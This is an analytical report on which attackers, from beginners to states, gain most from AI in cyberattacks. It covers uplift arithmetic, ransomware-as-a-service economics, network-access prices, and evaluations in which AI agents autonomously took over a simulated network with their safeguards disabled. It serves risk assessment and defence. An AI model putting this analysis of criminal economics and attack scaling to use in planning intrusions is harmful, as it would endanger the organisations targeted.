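# How much AI adds to the cyber capability of states and of low-resource criminals

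## Actor tiers and what uplift means

Cyber uplift is the extra capability that an attacker gains by using an AI model to break into computer systems. Most of these models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and code on request and can operate other software. Attackers use them to compose fraudulent emails, find flaws in programs, write malicious code and prepare attacks on particular targets. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned review of the evidence, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) document that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers already do this. The report leaves open whether AI has made attacks more numerous or more severe overall, because better detection can also increase the number of recorded attacks.

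It is hard to say which attackers gain from AI. They range from hobbyists with copied tools to intelligence services that spend years on one target, and a model that greatly helps the hobbyist may barely help the intelligence service. Comparing them requires some agreement on what attackers do, how to group them, and what counts as a gain.

### The steps of an intrusion

An intrusion is a chain of steps. The attacker first studies the target (reconnaissance) and prepares tools and servers. They then gain a foothold, often through phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file) or a flaw in internet-facing software. Next they run code, secure a way back in, gain administrator privileges and move from machine to machine (lateral movement). Finally, they copy data out (exfiltration), encrypt files and demand a ransom, or shut equipment down. Many analysts label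 these steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 "tactics". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that real attackers skip some tactics and return to others several times, rather than following the catalogue in order.

When every step of an attack must succeed, moderate help with all the steps can add more than excellent help with one, such as phishing. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, whatever happened before. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model that makes one step certain doubles that to about 6%, while a model that lifts every step to 80% raises the total to about 33%. Murray and colleagues use the same all-or-nothing rule in their risk models. They accept that it leaves out partial success and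 steps that improve the odds without being essential.

How much of the chain a model covers depends on whether it advises or acts. A person using a model as an adviser asks questions, tries the suggested code and reports any errors, and must still know what to ask and when an answer is wrong. An agent is a model connected to software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command without a person directing each step. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that people still set the strategy, divided up the work and stepped in when the system lost track of its progress or could not recover from a simple error.

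More recent tests have made that picture out of date. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest simulated network used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The network has no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title took it over without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network as recently as April 2026. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. AI used as an adviser mainly supplies knowledge, while an AI agent also supplies labour, and attackers differ in which of the two they are short of.

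### Two ways of sorting attackers

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber threats, sorted attackers into three groups in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024. The top group is highly capable states, which have ample resources and deep skill in both AI and hacking. The middle group is other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime groups, all of them skilled but short of some resources. The bottom group is less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. The NCSC rates this group as novices with only opportunistic intent. It also rated the uplift it expected for each group up to 2025. A newer NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028.

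RAND, an American research organisation, drew on expert advice to define a finer scale of five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5. It developed the scale for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how well an AI company would have to guard its models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run, against thieves of different strength. The table below condenses the definitions as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Its last column only loosely matches the levels to the NCSC's groups.

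| RAND level | Comparable team | Time | Budget for the operation, up to | What the attacker starts with | Nearest NCSC group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1 person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Bottom |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1 broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Bottom or middle |
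| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to the organisation | Middle |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Middle or top |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | Top |

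Ransomware groups, which encrypt or steal a victim's data and demand payment, belong in the NCSC's middle group. Well-established ones also fit OC3, the level at which Murray and colleagues model them. Hacking contractors are harder to place. The NCSC puts companies that serve states in the middle group and less-skilled hackers-for-hire in the bottom one. RAND does not give contractors their own level, though it lists industrial espionage organisations under OC3. A firm that works inside a state's operation, with that state's legal protection and access to its intercepted communications, would fit OC4 better.

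North Korea's cyber units have a state's resources but partly criminal aims. According to the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, the country uses its cyber activity both to raise revenue despite sanctions and to collect intelligence. RAND cites an allegation that the regime spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, around $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. That would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations at the $10 million ceiling for each. By resources, these units belong with the states, though an analyst who sorted by motive would class some of the same people as criminals.

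The scales themselves cause part of the blurring. RAND describes its levels as thresholds on a continuum, and they classify operations, not attackers. An experienced hacker who launches untargeted attacks is running an OC1 operation, and a capable gang's operation against a low-priority target counts as OC2. Murray and colleagues apply the scale to actors by rating each one at the highest level its operations reach. OC3 groups a disgruntled senior researcher, who has access but little money, with a criminal syndicate that has money but little access, on the grounds that robust defence against either costs about the same.

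Tools also spread between tiers. The NCSC thought it almost certain that capable criminal groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone who would pay, and its *Annual Review 2024* (2024) describes the spread of advanced intrusion tools as lowering the barrier to entry for both criminals and states. AI also complicates RAND's levels, which take into account how many people work on an operation and for how many months. If agents can do the work of nine professionals in a team of ten, one person might match an OC3 operation in labour and so seem to move up the scale, while still lacking the syndicate's servers and contacts.

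The capabilities of attackers at the top of the scale are the hardest to check. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5 attackers. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Uplift, and compared with what

Marginal uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with an AI model and what the same attacker would achieve with the best available alternative, called the baseline. Bengio and colleagues use a similar idea in their discussion of biological weapons, where they define an uplift study as a systematic comparison of people who have an AI system with a relevant baseline, such as internet access alone.

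The uplift a model appears to give can depend heavily on the baseline. A hypothetical beginner might succeed in 1% of attempts unaided, 4% with a rented criminal toolkit and 5% with an AI model. The model makes success five times as likely compared with working unaided, but only 25% more likely compared with the toolkit, which the beginner could have rented anyway. For a state operator, the baseline is the tools, servers and trained staff it already has. RAND notes that once those investments are made, one more attack costs far less than the full price of developing the capability. For a company about to release a model, the baseline includes every model already on the market.

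Murray and colleagues use another baseline, a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI, and compare it with one in which every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. This comparison measures the effect of AI as a whole, so using it to estimate the effect of releasing one more model will usually give too high a figure.

Once the baseline is settled, uplift can be expressed in two ways. If *p*₀ is the chance of success with the baseline and *p*₁ is the chance with the model, relative uplift is the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ and absolute uplift is the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀. The two measures can rank actors differently. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 5% and a state team's from 60% to 80%. The beginner has the larger relative uplift (a factor of 5, against 1.33), but the state team has the larger absolute uplift (20 percentage points, against 4). Relative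 uplift is also capped when the baseline is high and hard to measure when it is very low. A team that starts at 60% cannot improve by more than a factor of 1.67, however good the model. A beginner's ratio depends heavily on whether the starting point was 1% or 0.1%, and a small study could hardly detect that difference.

### Four things AI may change

Success per attempt is only part of the harm. Murray and colleagues break the expected yearly damage from one type of attack into four quantities:

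expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

"Efficacy uplift" is a rise in the chance that an attack succeeds, and "volume uplift" is a rise in the number of attacks. "Target uplift" is the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims, which mainly increases the damage per successful attack. The number of attackers can also grow when people who previously could not mount an attack begin to try.

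Total harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes, the success rate and the damage per success, so modest changes compound. A thousand attackers who each make ten attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $20,000 of damage per success cause $2 million of harm a year. If each quantity rose by half, the total would be about $10 million, whereas raising only one by half would bring it to $3 million.

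A rise in one quantity can also come with a fall in another. Valuable targets tend to have better defences, so an attacker who switches to them may succeed less often and still do more harm. Murray and colleagues therefore use separate scenarios for small and large targets, both for ransomware against companies and for sabotage of infrastructure sites. If AI draws in thousands of beginners, the average success rate can fall even while every individual attacker improves, and anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that AI was not helping. These models also measure harm in dollars for simplicity, which suits ransomware much better than espionage, where the loss may be a secret with no price.

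### Three rival claims, and what depends on them

One view is that beginners gain most from AI, because a model supplies the knowledge they lack. A second is that mid-tier groups gain most, because they know enough to use a model's help well but lack the staff to do everything themselves. A third is that states gain most, because they can automate work their skilled operators now do by hand and so run far more operations at once. More than one of these views could be right, since each uses a different measure of gain: the number of new attackers and their odds of success for beginners, the difficulty of the targets for mid-tier groups, and the number of operations for states.

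Which attackers gain most from AI matters whenever a company decides whether to offer a model to everyone, restrict it to vetted users or publish its weights. If beginners gain most, refusals and account bans on public products reduce the danger, but publishing the weights removes these protections because anyone can then run the model without supervision. If states gain most, blocking beginners' questions does little to reduce the danger, and theft of the weights becomes a larger concern.

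Defenders have to decide which tiers of attacker to spend money on stopping. The British government had invested £2.6 billion under its Cyber Security Strategy by the time the NCSC published *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, and in November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* called for urgent further investment in resilience. Protection becomes much more burdensome at higher tiers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about AI companies' research secrets, find that defences against OC1 and OC2 amount to ordinary good practice. At OC4 and OC5 they include isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and some may be impossible without government help. Few organisations could operate under such restrictions, and most do not need to. The NCSC describes ransomware as the most pervasive threat to British organisations, while RUSI's *Hostile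 States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC's chief executive has attributed 75% of cyber attacks on the country's infrastructure to hostile states. A small firm and a power station can therefore sensibly spend on different defences in response to the same evidence about uplift.

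## Why the same AI model is worth different amounts to different attackers

How much an attacker gains from AI depends heavily on where that attacker started, and a little arithmetic shows why.

### Success along the whole chain

When all *n* steps of an attack must succeed, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ:

P = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The steps do not have to be independent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked. Murray and colleagues asked their experts for estimates in this form. The table applies the formula to three invented attackers, each facing five equally hard steps.

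| Attacker | Chance at each step, without and with AI | Chance of completing the attack | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.24% → 7.8% | 32 times | 7.5 points |
| Mid-tier group | 0.6 → 0.8 | 7.8% → 33% | 4.2 times | 25 points |
| Elite team | 0.9 → 0.95 | 59% → 77% | 1.3 times | 18 points |

The beginner gets by far the largest relative uplift from AI but the smallest absolute uplift. The beginner's chance of success doubles at each of the five steps, so the chance of completing the whole operation rises 32-fold, but the beginner still fails more than nine times in ten. The elite team improves only slightly at each step, yet its failures fall from 41 to 23 in every hundred operations.

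The mid-tier group has the largest absolute gain, although its chance of success at each step rises by less than the beginner's. AI halves the chance of failure at each step for both the mid-tier group and the elite team. When AI does this, the absolute gain is greatest for an attacker who starts with about a 0.73 chance of success at each step. Weaker attackers are still too likely to fail at some step, and stronger ones have less left to gain. Real models will not help every attacker by the same rule, so this arithmetic cannot show who gains most in practice. Across nine risk scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more, though most of their estimates came from language models prompted to answer as experts would.

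*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies the same mathematics to production, which it models as a string of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the product. An improvement in one task is therefore worth more when the other tasks are done well. If an AI model adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success at one step of a five-step attack, the beginner, who has a 0.3 chance at each of the other four steps, gains only 0.08 percentage points of overall success. The elite team gains 6.6 points, 81 times as much.

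Kremer also assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one within a chain. Attackers are a little less constrained, because some steps can be done in more than one way. If one route into a network has a 0.3 chance of working, adding a second, independent route with the same chance raises the attacker's overall chance to 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51. For an attacker whose routes each have a 0.9 chance, the second route raises it only from 0.9 to 0.99. A model that suggests extra routes therefore helps weak attackers more than strong ones at that step.

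### More operations from the same staff

Attackers can also gain by running more operations or running them faster. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this "throughput uplift".

Suppose skilled labour limits a team to 20 operations a year. If AI removes 80% of the hours each operation takes, the same people can run 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100, even if they are no better at any step. Removing a share *s* of the hours multiplies capacity by 1/(1 − *s*), so small further savings add a lot of capacity when *s* is already high. A saving of 90% would allow 200 operations, and 95% would allow 400.

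For the elite team in the table, running 100 operations a year instead of 20 raises the expected number of successes from 12 to 59. Its better success rate alone would raise that number only to 15, and both changes together raise it to 77. A beginner who made 100 attempts a year instead of 20, with no improvement in skill, would still expect only one success every four years. Extra volume helps already skilled attackers most, and the claim that states gain most from AI rests largely on this point.

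The calculation assumes that the team is limited mainly by labour. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that this is true even of well-resourced groups, which have to choose among targets because people can manage only so many intrusions at once. They suggest that with agents, processing power could become the main limit. Attackers would have uses for the extra capacity, since *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that more vulnerabilities exist than they have the capacity to exploit. Criminals could benefit in the same way. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) models the attacker as a skilled, profit-seeking criminal who is short mainly of labour and can make money even with a low success rate if attempts are cheap enough.

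Some of the time saved will go on checking the model's work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* reports that operators in one state-linked campaign had to test whether the stolen credentials the model reported actually worked, which slowed them down. If checking takes 20% of the hours each operation originally took, the team can run 50 operations instead of 100. The extra operations may also be worth less, since a state will usually have gone after its most valuable targets first.

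Volume is less effective against a target with several layers of defence. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for the chance *L* that at least one of *N* independent attacks gets through *n* defences, when each defence fails with probability *p*:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

If an attack must get past ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have a combined 0.1% chance of causing a breach. Each further defence of the same quality offsets a 2.3-fold increase in attacks, so three more would offset a twelvefold increase. Lohn's formula describes one well-defended target, but a ransomware group that does not care whom it hits can spread its attempts over thousands of weaker ones.

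### Why beginners might gain most

In ordinary work, AI has often narrowed the gap between weak and strong performers, a pattern known as skill-levelling. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) reviews field experiments in customer support, sales, professional writing and consulting in which weaker workers gained most. Inexperienced online sales agents, for example, gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. The paper finds that in these cases the AI either supplied expertise the weaker workers lacked or handled tasks where its output was reliably good. One customer-support assistant, trained on the conversations of successful agents, passed their habits on to novices. Beginner hackers lack the same kind of practical knowledge, such as what an error message means or which fault to look for next.

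AI may help beginners less once it can work by itself instead of only giving advice. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass hard problems to more knowledgeable people. In the model, AI that can only give advice benefits the least knowledgeable most, because it solves their hard problems without competing for their routine work. AI that can work by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can use it for routine work and apply their expertise to far more of that work. Total output is higher when AI can work by itself.

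This theory is about wages and firms, so it applies only loosely to cyberattacks, where a lone criminal has no employer. It still gives a reason to expect the largest gains to shift from beginners towards experts as attackers move from chatbots to agents. But in the theory, the least knowledgeable people also gain from autonomous AI when it knows as much as the solvers did.

### Why expertise might make AI more useful

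An expert knows which tasks to give a model and can tell when its answer is wrong. Dang and Nguyen call the expertise needed to judge a model's answers the "judgement burden", and argue that gaps between users widen when users have to supply that expertise themselves. They cite an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor. Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different parts of it to act on, and the strong performers' results improved while the weak performers' results got worse.

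Technical work can show the same pattern. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) covers system administrators, whose skills overlap with those of intruders. They reported that AI let them do more advanced tasks, but one estimated that it could do "60 to 70%" of a task, with expertise still needed for the rest. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which covers criminal forums, found that AI coding tools were mostly useful to people who already had skills, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts.

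The value of checking a model's answers depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose they are right 60% of the time. A beginner who cannot spot the errors completes 60% of steps and 7.8% of five-step attacks. An expert who spots every error and redoes those steps by hand, succeeding 90% of the time, completes 96% of steps and 82% of attacks. If the model is right 99% of the time, the expert's advantage almost disappears, with the beginner completing 95% of attacks and the expert 99.5%.

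*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a person working with AI can beat both the person alone and the AI alone only while the AI is strong enough to help but too weak to replace the person. That period may already be ending for some technical steps, given that models have taken over AISI's hardest simulated network without human help. AI may take longer to replace people in choosing targets or judging whether a stolen document matters.

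How much an attacker gains from an AI model may depend on skill in using AI rather than expertise in hacking. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Skill at drawing out, filtering and verifying the model's answers predicted who gained from it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were poor at this gained little or even lost ground. If the same holds for attackers, a newcomer who is good with AI tools could gain more than a veteran who uses them badly, and sorting attackers only by hacking experience would hide the difference.

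Deadlines may also affect how much a model is worth to an attacker. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI evens out skill differences when time is short and favours experts when time is unlimited. It also cites a study of professional open-source developers who thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 20%. Attackers' own accounts of how much AI helps them therefore deserve caution.

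### Why the middle might gain most

Together, the two arguments suggest that mid-tier groups gain the most from AI. Beginners have the most to learn but cannot check what a model tells them, and elite teams already have most of what it offers. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, makes this argument about moderately resourced criminals and North Korean groups. In its account, these groups know enough to test and use AI output, but previously lacked the resources to work at the speed and scale that AI now allows. Less skilled operators often miss the model's mistakes, and the major states have so far only refined what they could already do.

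Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) make a similar point about biosecurity in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. They suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. They also expect states to gain less in relative terms, but say even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff and advanced infrastructure.

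If AI removes 80% of the hours an operation takes, every attacker limited by labour can do five times as much, and the state gains the most operations because it started with the most people. A shortage of staff alone therefore does not explain why mid-tier groups would benefit especially from AI. One possible explanation is that AI lets them run operations that were previously too large for them. An operation that takes the labour of 30 skilled people is out of reach for a ten-person syndicate, but with 80% fewer hours it takes only six. A large agency could already run that operation, and the remaining work is still too much for a lone beginner.

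The argument is weaker if models stop making many mistakes, because beginners then no longer need to check them. Ide and Talamàs's model even gives a contrary result for advanced autonomous AI, with the least and the most knowledgeable people both gaining while the weakest of the former solvers move back into routine work. CSIS's view of states also concerns how sophisticated their operations are, so it is little guide to how many more they could run.

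### When one step does not improve

All these gains can shrink to almost nothing if one necessary step stays as hard as before. Suppose AI makes four of an extortionist's five steps certain to succeed but doesn't help with laundering the ransom, which a beginner manages 5% of the time. The beginner then has at most a 5% chance of profiting from an attack. A bottleneck also limits volume. A crew that can launder the proceeds of only 25 attacks a year gains little from being able to run 100. Hughes and colleagues list cashing out, dull administrative work and customer management among the main barriers to growth for criminal businesses. AI may well help with the administrative work, but it is less clear that it can provide a trusted money launderer.

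Staying hidden is a different kind of bottleneck, because every attempt is another chance for the defender to notice. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers who learn from their failures and face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 unnoticed is below 5%. Doubling the detection risk to 10% cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million. Lohn adds that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so an agent's speed may be little use to a spy who wants to stay in a network for years.

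When attackers must still do one step themselves, better AI can first narrow the gap between their success rates and then widen it again. Suppose a model takes over four of the five steps whenever it does them better than the attacker, while the beginner completes the last step 30% of the time and the elite team 90%. Without AI, their overall success rates are 59 percentage points apart. If the model completes each of its four steps 90% of the time, the beginner's rate rises to 20% and the elite team's stays at 59%, so the gap falls to 39 points. If the model never fails at those steps, the beginner reaches 30% and the elite team 90%, and the gap grows to 60 points. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) finds the same pattern in many of the cases it studies in a general theory of automation.

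Attackers can respond to some bottlenecks by spending more time on them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models workers who put the time that automation saves into the remaining tasks, which become more valuable. A team that no longer writes its own code could spend those hours covering its tracks. More hours will not give the team a money launderer's contacts, however, so people who control that service could raise their fees and take part of the gain. The order of the steps also matters, because *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that a series of neighbouring tasks can be automated at once. Attackers might then see little benefit for a long time, followed by a sudden jump once no person has to step in between stages.

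Which bottleneck matters depends on the attacker's aim. A spy needs to stay hidden but has no ransom to launder, and a saboteur may not need a payout or long-term access. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links in the economy slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since damaging a single link can cause very large economic losses.

### What each account predicts

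These accounts predict different results in experiments where people attack practice systems with and without AI, and different patterns in records of real attacks.

| If this account is right | Experiments should find | Real attacks should show |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners gain most (skill-levelling) | Beginners with AI approach the scores of trained people without it, and the spread of scores narrows | Many new attackers with no track record completing attacks that used to take training |
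| Expertise complements AI | Experts gain more from the same model, and beginners act on more of its wrong answers | Successful AI use mostly by people who were already capable |
| The middle gains most | People with some training gain more percentage points than novices or experts | Established mid-tier groups hitting more victims, or better defended ones, with few new groups appearing |
| States gain most through scale | Experts succeed about as often as before but need far fewer hours | The same state groups running many more operations at once, with familiar methods |
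| One bottleneck holds everyone back | Scores rise on single steps but hardly at all on complete attacks | More break-ins, without a matching rise in ransoms collected or in long undetected stays |

A rise in the total number of attacks would fit several rows, so we would need to know who carried out the attacks to choose between them. Hughes and colleagues describe two extremes for the criminal market. In "Vibercrime", coding assistants bring in more people and a glut of poor-quality criminal products, but the business of cybercrime changes little. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", individuals run packaged, largely automated criminal operations, and rival groups compete harder for infected machines, servers and customers.

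The design of an experiment can also affect which attackers appear to gain most from AI. If deadlines and autonomy have the effects that the research above suggests, a two-hour contest with a chatbot will tend to favour beginners, and a two-week exercise with agents will tend to favour experts. Running both versions with the same participants would show how much of the difference is due to the attackers and how much to the test.

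## What attackers can already buy or build without AI

An experiment that compares people with and without AI can easily omit a third option, paying someone else to do the difficult part. Criminals can rent most of what they need for an attack, and states have tools, access and contractors they have built up over years. These alternatives are the baselines for measuring what AI adds.

### How criminals divide the work

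Hughes and colleagues trace the criminal service market to people who bought attack tools and could not operate them. Sellers began charging for help, then found that running the tools for customers paid better than selling them. This market, known as cybercrime-as-a-service, now covers almost every step of an attack.

Ransomware-as-a-service is the most complete package attackers can buy. Developers maintain the malware and servers, and customers called affiliates carry out the attacks. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 120 ransomware brands active in 2025 (*The evolving threat landscape*, 2026). Public programmes let almost anyone sign up. The package can include software that assembles the malware, tools for stealing data, a website for leaking it, ransom negotiators and money laundering.

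Ransomware administrators take a share of each ransom. Qilin, a dominant brand in 2025, lets affiliates keep 80% to 85%, one of the highest rates. LockBit, which has struggled since police took it down in 2024, charges about $500 for access to its newest version. DragonForce will also analyse the stolen data and write call scripts and letters to pressure the victim, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom.

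Other ransomware groups buy much less. Semi-closed groups recruit skilled affiliates they trust. Closed groups such as Cl0p write their own malware, run many of their own servers and carry out the attacks themselves. A fair baseline for Cl0p is therefore very different from one for a Qilin affiliate.

Affiliates can also buy access to a victim's network from initial access brokers, who break into organisations and sell the access to others. Some of it comes from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. A police operation in November 2025 took down infrastructure connected to hundreds of thousands of infected machines, which held millions of stolen credentials. Piracy Monitor's *Europol*, a digest of Europol's 2025 assessment, reports that criminals can also subscribe to infostealers and phishing kits (ready-made packages for running fake login pages), and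 can buy manuals or individual coaching.

The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the average price of network access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. At the 2026 price, access to one network and a LockBit subscription together cost $939, which is within the $1,000 budget that RAND gives its lowest level of attacker. That amount won't necessarily buy a successful attack. Darkweb IQ, which collected the access prices, attributes the fall to a glut of cheap listings that are of limited use, and access to a large American or European company costs more.

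Most people in this market seem to specialise. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied 50,761 accounts on nine fraud-related boards of Dread, a dark-web forum. They sorted the boards into six stages, from hacking tools to laundering, and found that 71.6% of users posted about only one stage. Just 89 accounts were active in all three later stages and at least one earlier one.

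This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because many of those users posted once or twice and left. The study also reports that the boards for the later stages share fewer users than chance would predict, but its estimate of the overlap expected by chance hardly depends on the size of the boards. The banking and laundering boards share 259 users, whereas two boards that small would share about 141 if people had joined them at random.

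### One beginner, several baselines

A hypothetical beginner might succeed in 1% of attacks alone, 20% with a rented service and 22% with an AI model. With the model, the beginner is 22 times as likely to succeed as when working alone (a gain of 21 percentage points), but only 1.1 times as likely as with the rented service (a gain of 2 points).

Some beginners can't get the service, because they lack the money or don't know whom to trust. If a share *a* of beginners can rent it and the rest work alone, the average uplift from AI, in percentage points, is:

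22 − [20*a* + 1 × (1 − *a*)] = 21 − 19*a*

When half of the attackers can rent the capability, the average uplift from AI is 11.5 points. The uplift depends as much on access to criminal services as on the quality of the AI model.

The comparison also leaves out the possibility that a beginner could use both the service and the model. If using both worked 35% of the time, AI would add 15 percentage points to the success rate of someone who already had the service.

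Success rates also leave out income. Suppose each success brings in $60,000, roughly the median ransom in 2025, and the service keeps 20%, leaving the beginner $48,000. At a 20% success rate, an attempt through the service earns the beginner an average of 0.20 × $48,000 = $9,600. At a 22% success rate, an attempt with AI alone earns an average of 0.22 × $60,000 = $13,200, before costs. The chance of success is only a tenth higher, but expected income is 38% higher, mostly because the beginner keeps the whole ransom.

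### Could AI replace the services?

Ransomware criminals probably don't need AI very much. They can already buy the technical parts of an attack from criminal services, and an AI model cannot easily replace their laundering networks or their reputations. Reputation matters because a victim who pays to keep stolen data secret has to trust the criminals not to release it.

Attackers would save little money by replacing access brokers. Chainalysis, the source of most of the payment figures in The Record, traced about $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, less than 2% of the roughly $820 million in ransoms. It expects the broker figure to rise as it identifies more accounts.

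More attacks may not bring in much more money either. The number of attacks that ransomware groups claimed rose by 50% in 2025, but only 28% of victims paid, a record low. Total payments were roughly flat, judging by the early counts for each year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports a fall because it compares the early count for 2025 with a revised count for 2024, which was first put at $813 million. If 50% more attacks produced about the same income, a tool that mainly increases the number of attacks is worth less to criminals, though the extra victims are still harmed.

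On the 2025 median ransom of $59,565, a Qilin affiliate gives the platform about $9,000 to $12,000. An affiliate who could do the same work with an AI model instead would have a strong reason to leave.

Relying on other criminals is also risky. Marketplace administrators often disappear with their users' money. In 2025, LockBit's negotiation messages leaked, and so did the internal chats of another group, BlackBasta. Europol finds closed groups harder to identify, partly because they use fewer criminal services and so leave fewer traces in data that police seize or rivals leak. AI could give a small crew some of that protection without the years its members would otherwise need to build trust.

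AI would not entirely remove a criminal's need to trust others. A criminal who uses a commercial model gives the company that runs it a record of the work, and Hughes and colleagues note that police could use chatbots to monitor criminals. Running an open-weight model avoids that problem, but the criminal then needs the hardware and skill to run it.

A third possibility is that the services add AI to their own products, so a beginner who rents a phishing kit can benefit from AI without using a model. Europol reports that ransomware platforms are adding AI features to attract affiliates. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange and was probably built with a commercial AI coding product. There is some evidence that its makers supply it to several groups.

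Chainalysis thinks AI is already helping to industrialise the sale of access, so part of the recent fall in prices may be an effect of AI. If so, an assessor who uses the 2026 market as the baseline "without AI" will include some of AI's contribution in it and underestimate AI's total effect.

### What the forums show about adoption

Sundriyal and colleagues searched about 373,000 posts and comments on Dread for 32 AI-related expressions and found matches in 0.30%. Matches rose from an average of 1.4 a month before the release of ChatGPT to 29.1 a month afterwards. The hacking board accounted for 62% of the matches, while the boards on attacking banks and laundering money had a total of eight over eight years.

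That pattern is consistent with AI helping with technical preparation and doing little for cashing out. But word counts only measure what people talk about, and a fraudster who uses a chatbot to polish a message to a bank has no reason to mention it. The laundering board is also small.

Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and analysed about 3,200 of them by hand. They found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of agents running the logistics of cybercrime. AI had made the most difference in businesses that already depended on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

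A chatbot may also be unable to replace everything beginners want from forums. New members wanted company and a place in the community as well as technical knowledge, and many disliked the idea of getting them from a machine.

A further sample, which runs to July 2026, shows faster adoption. From January, forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale, as ordinary software developers were doing. They used it mostly for general programming, and newcomers complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful. Others announced projects they had finished with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from them.

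Hughes and colleagues argue that large gains from AI would have left more evidence. People who had found a reliable method would sell it, as they sell everything else, and a market in guides and tools would appear. This argument is persuasive for beginners, who look for guides and tools on open forums, but much less so for organised groups. The study covers only forums that anyone can join, and a closed ransomware crew has good reason to keep a profitable method secret. The data also end in July 2026, so they can't show what criminals have done with models released since then.

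### AI products sold to criminals

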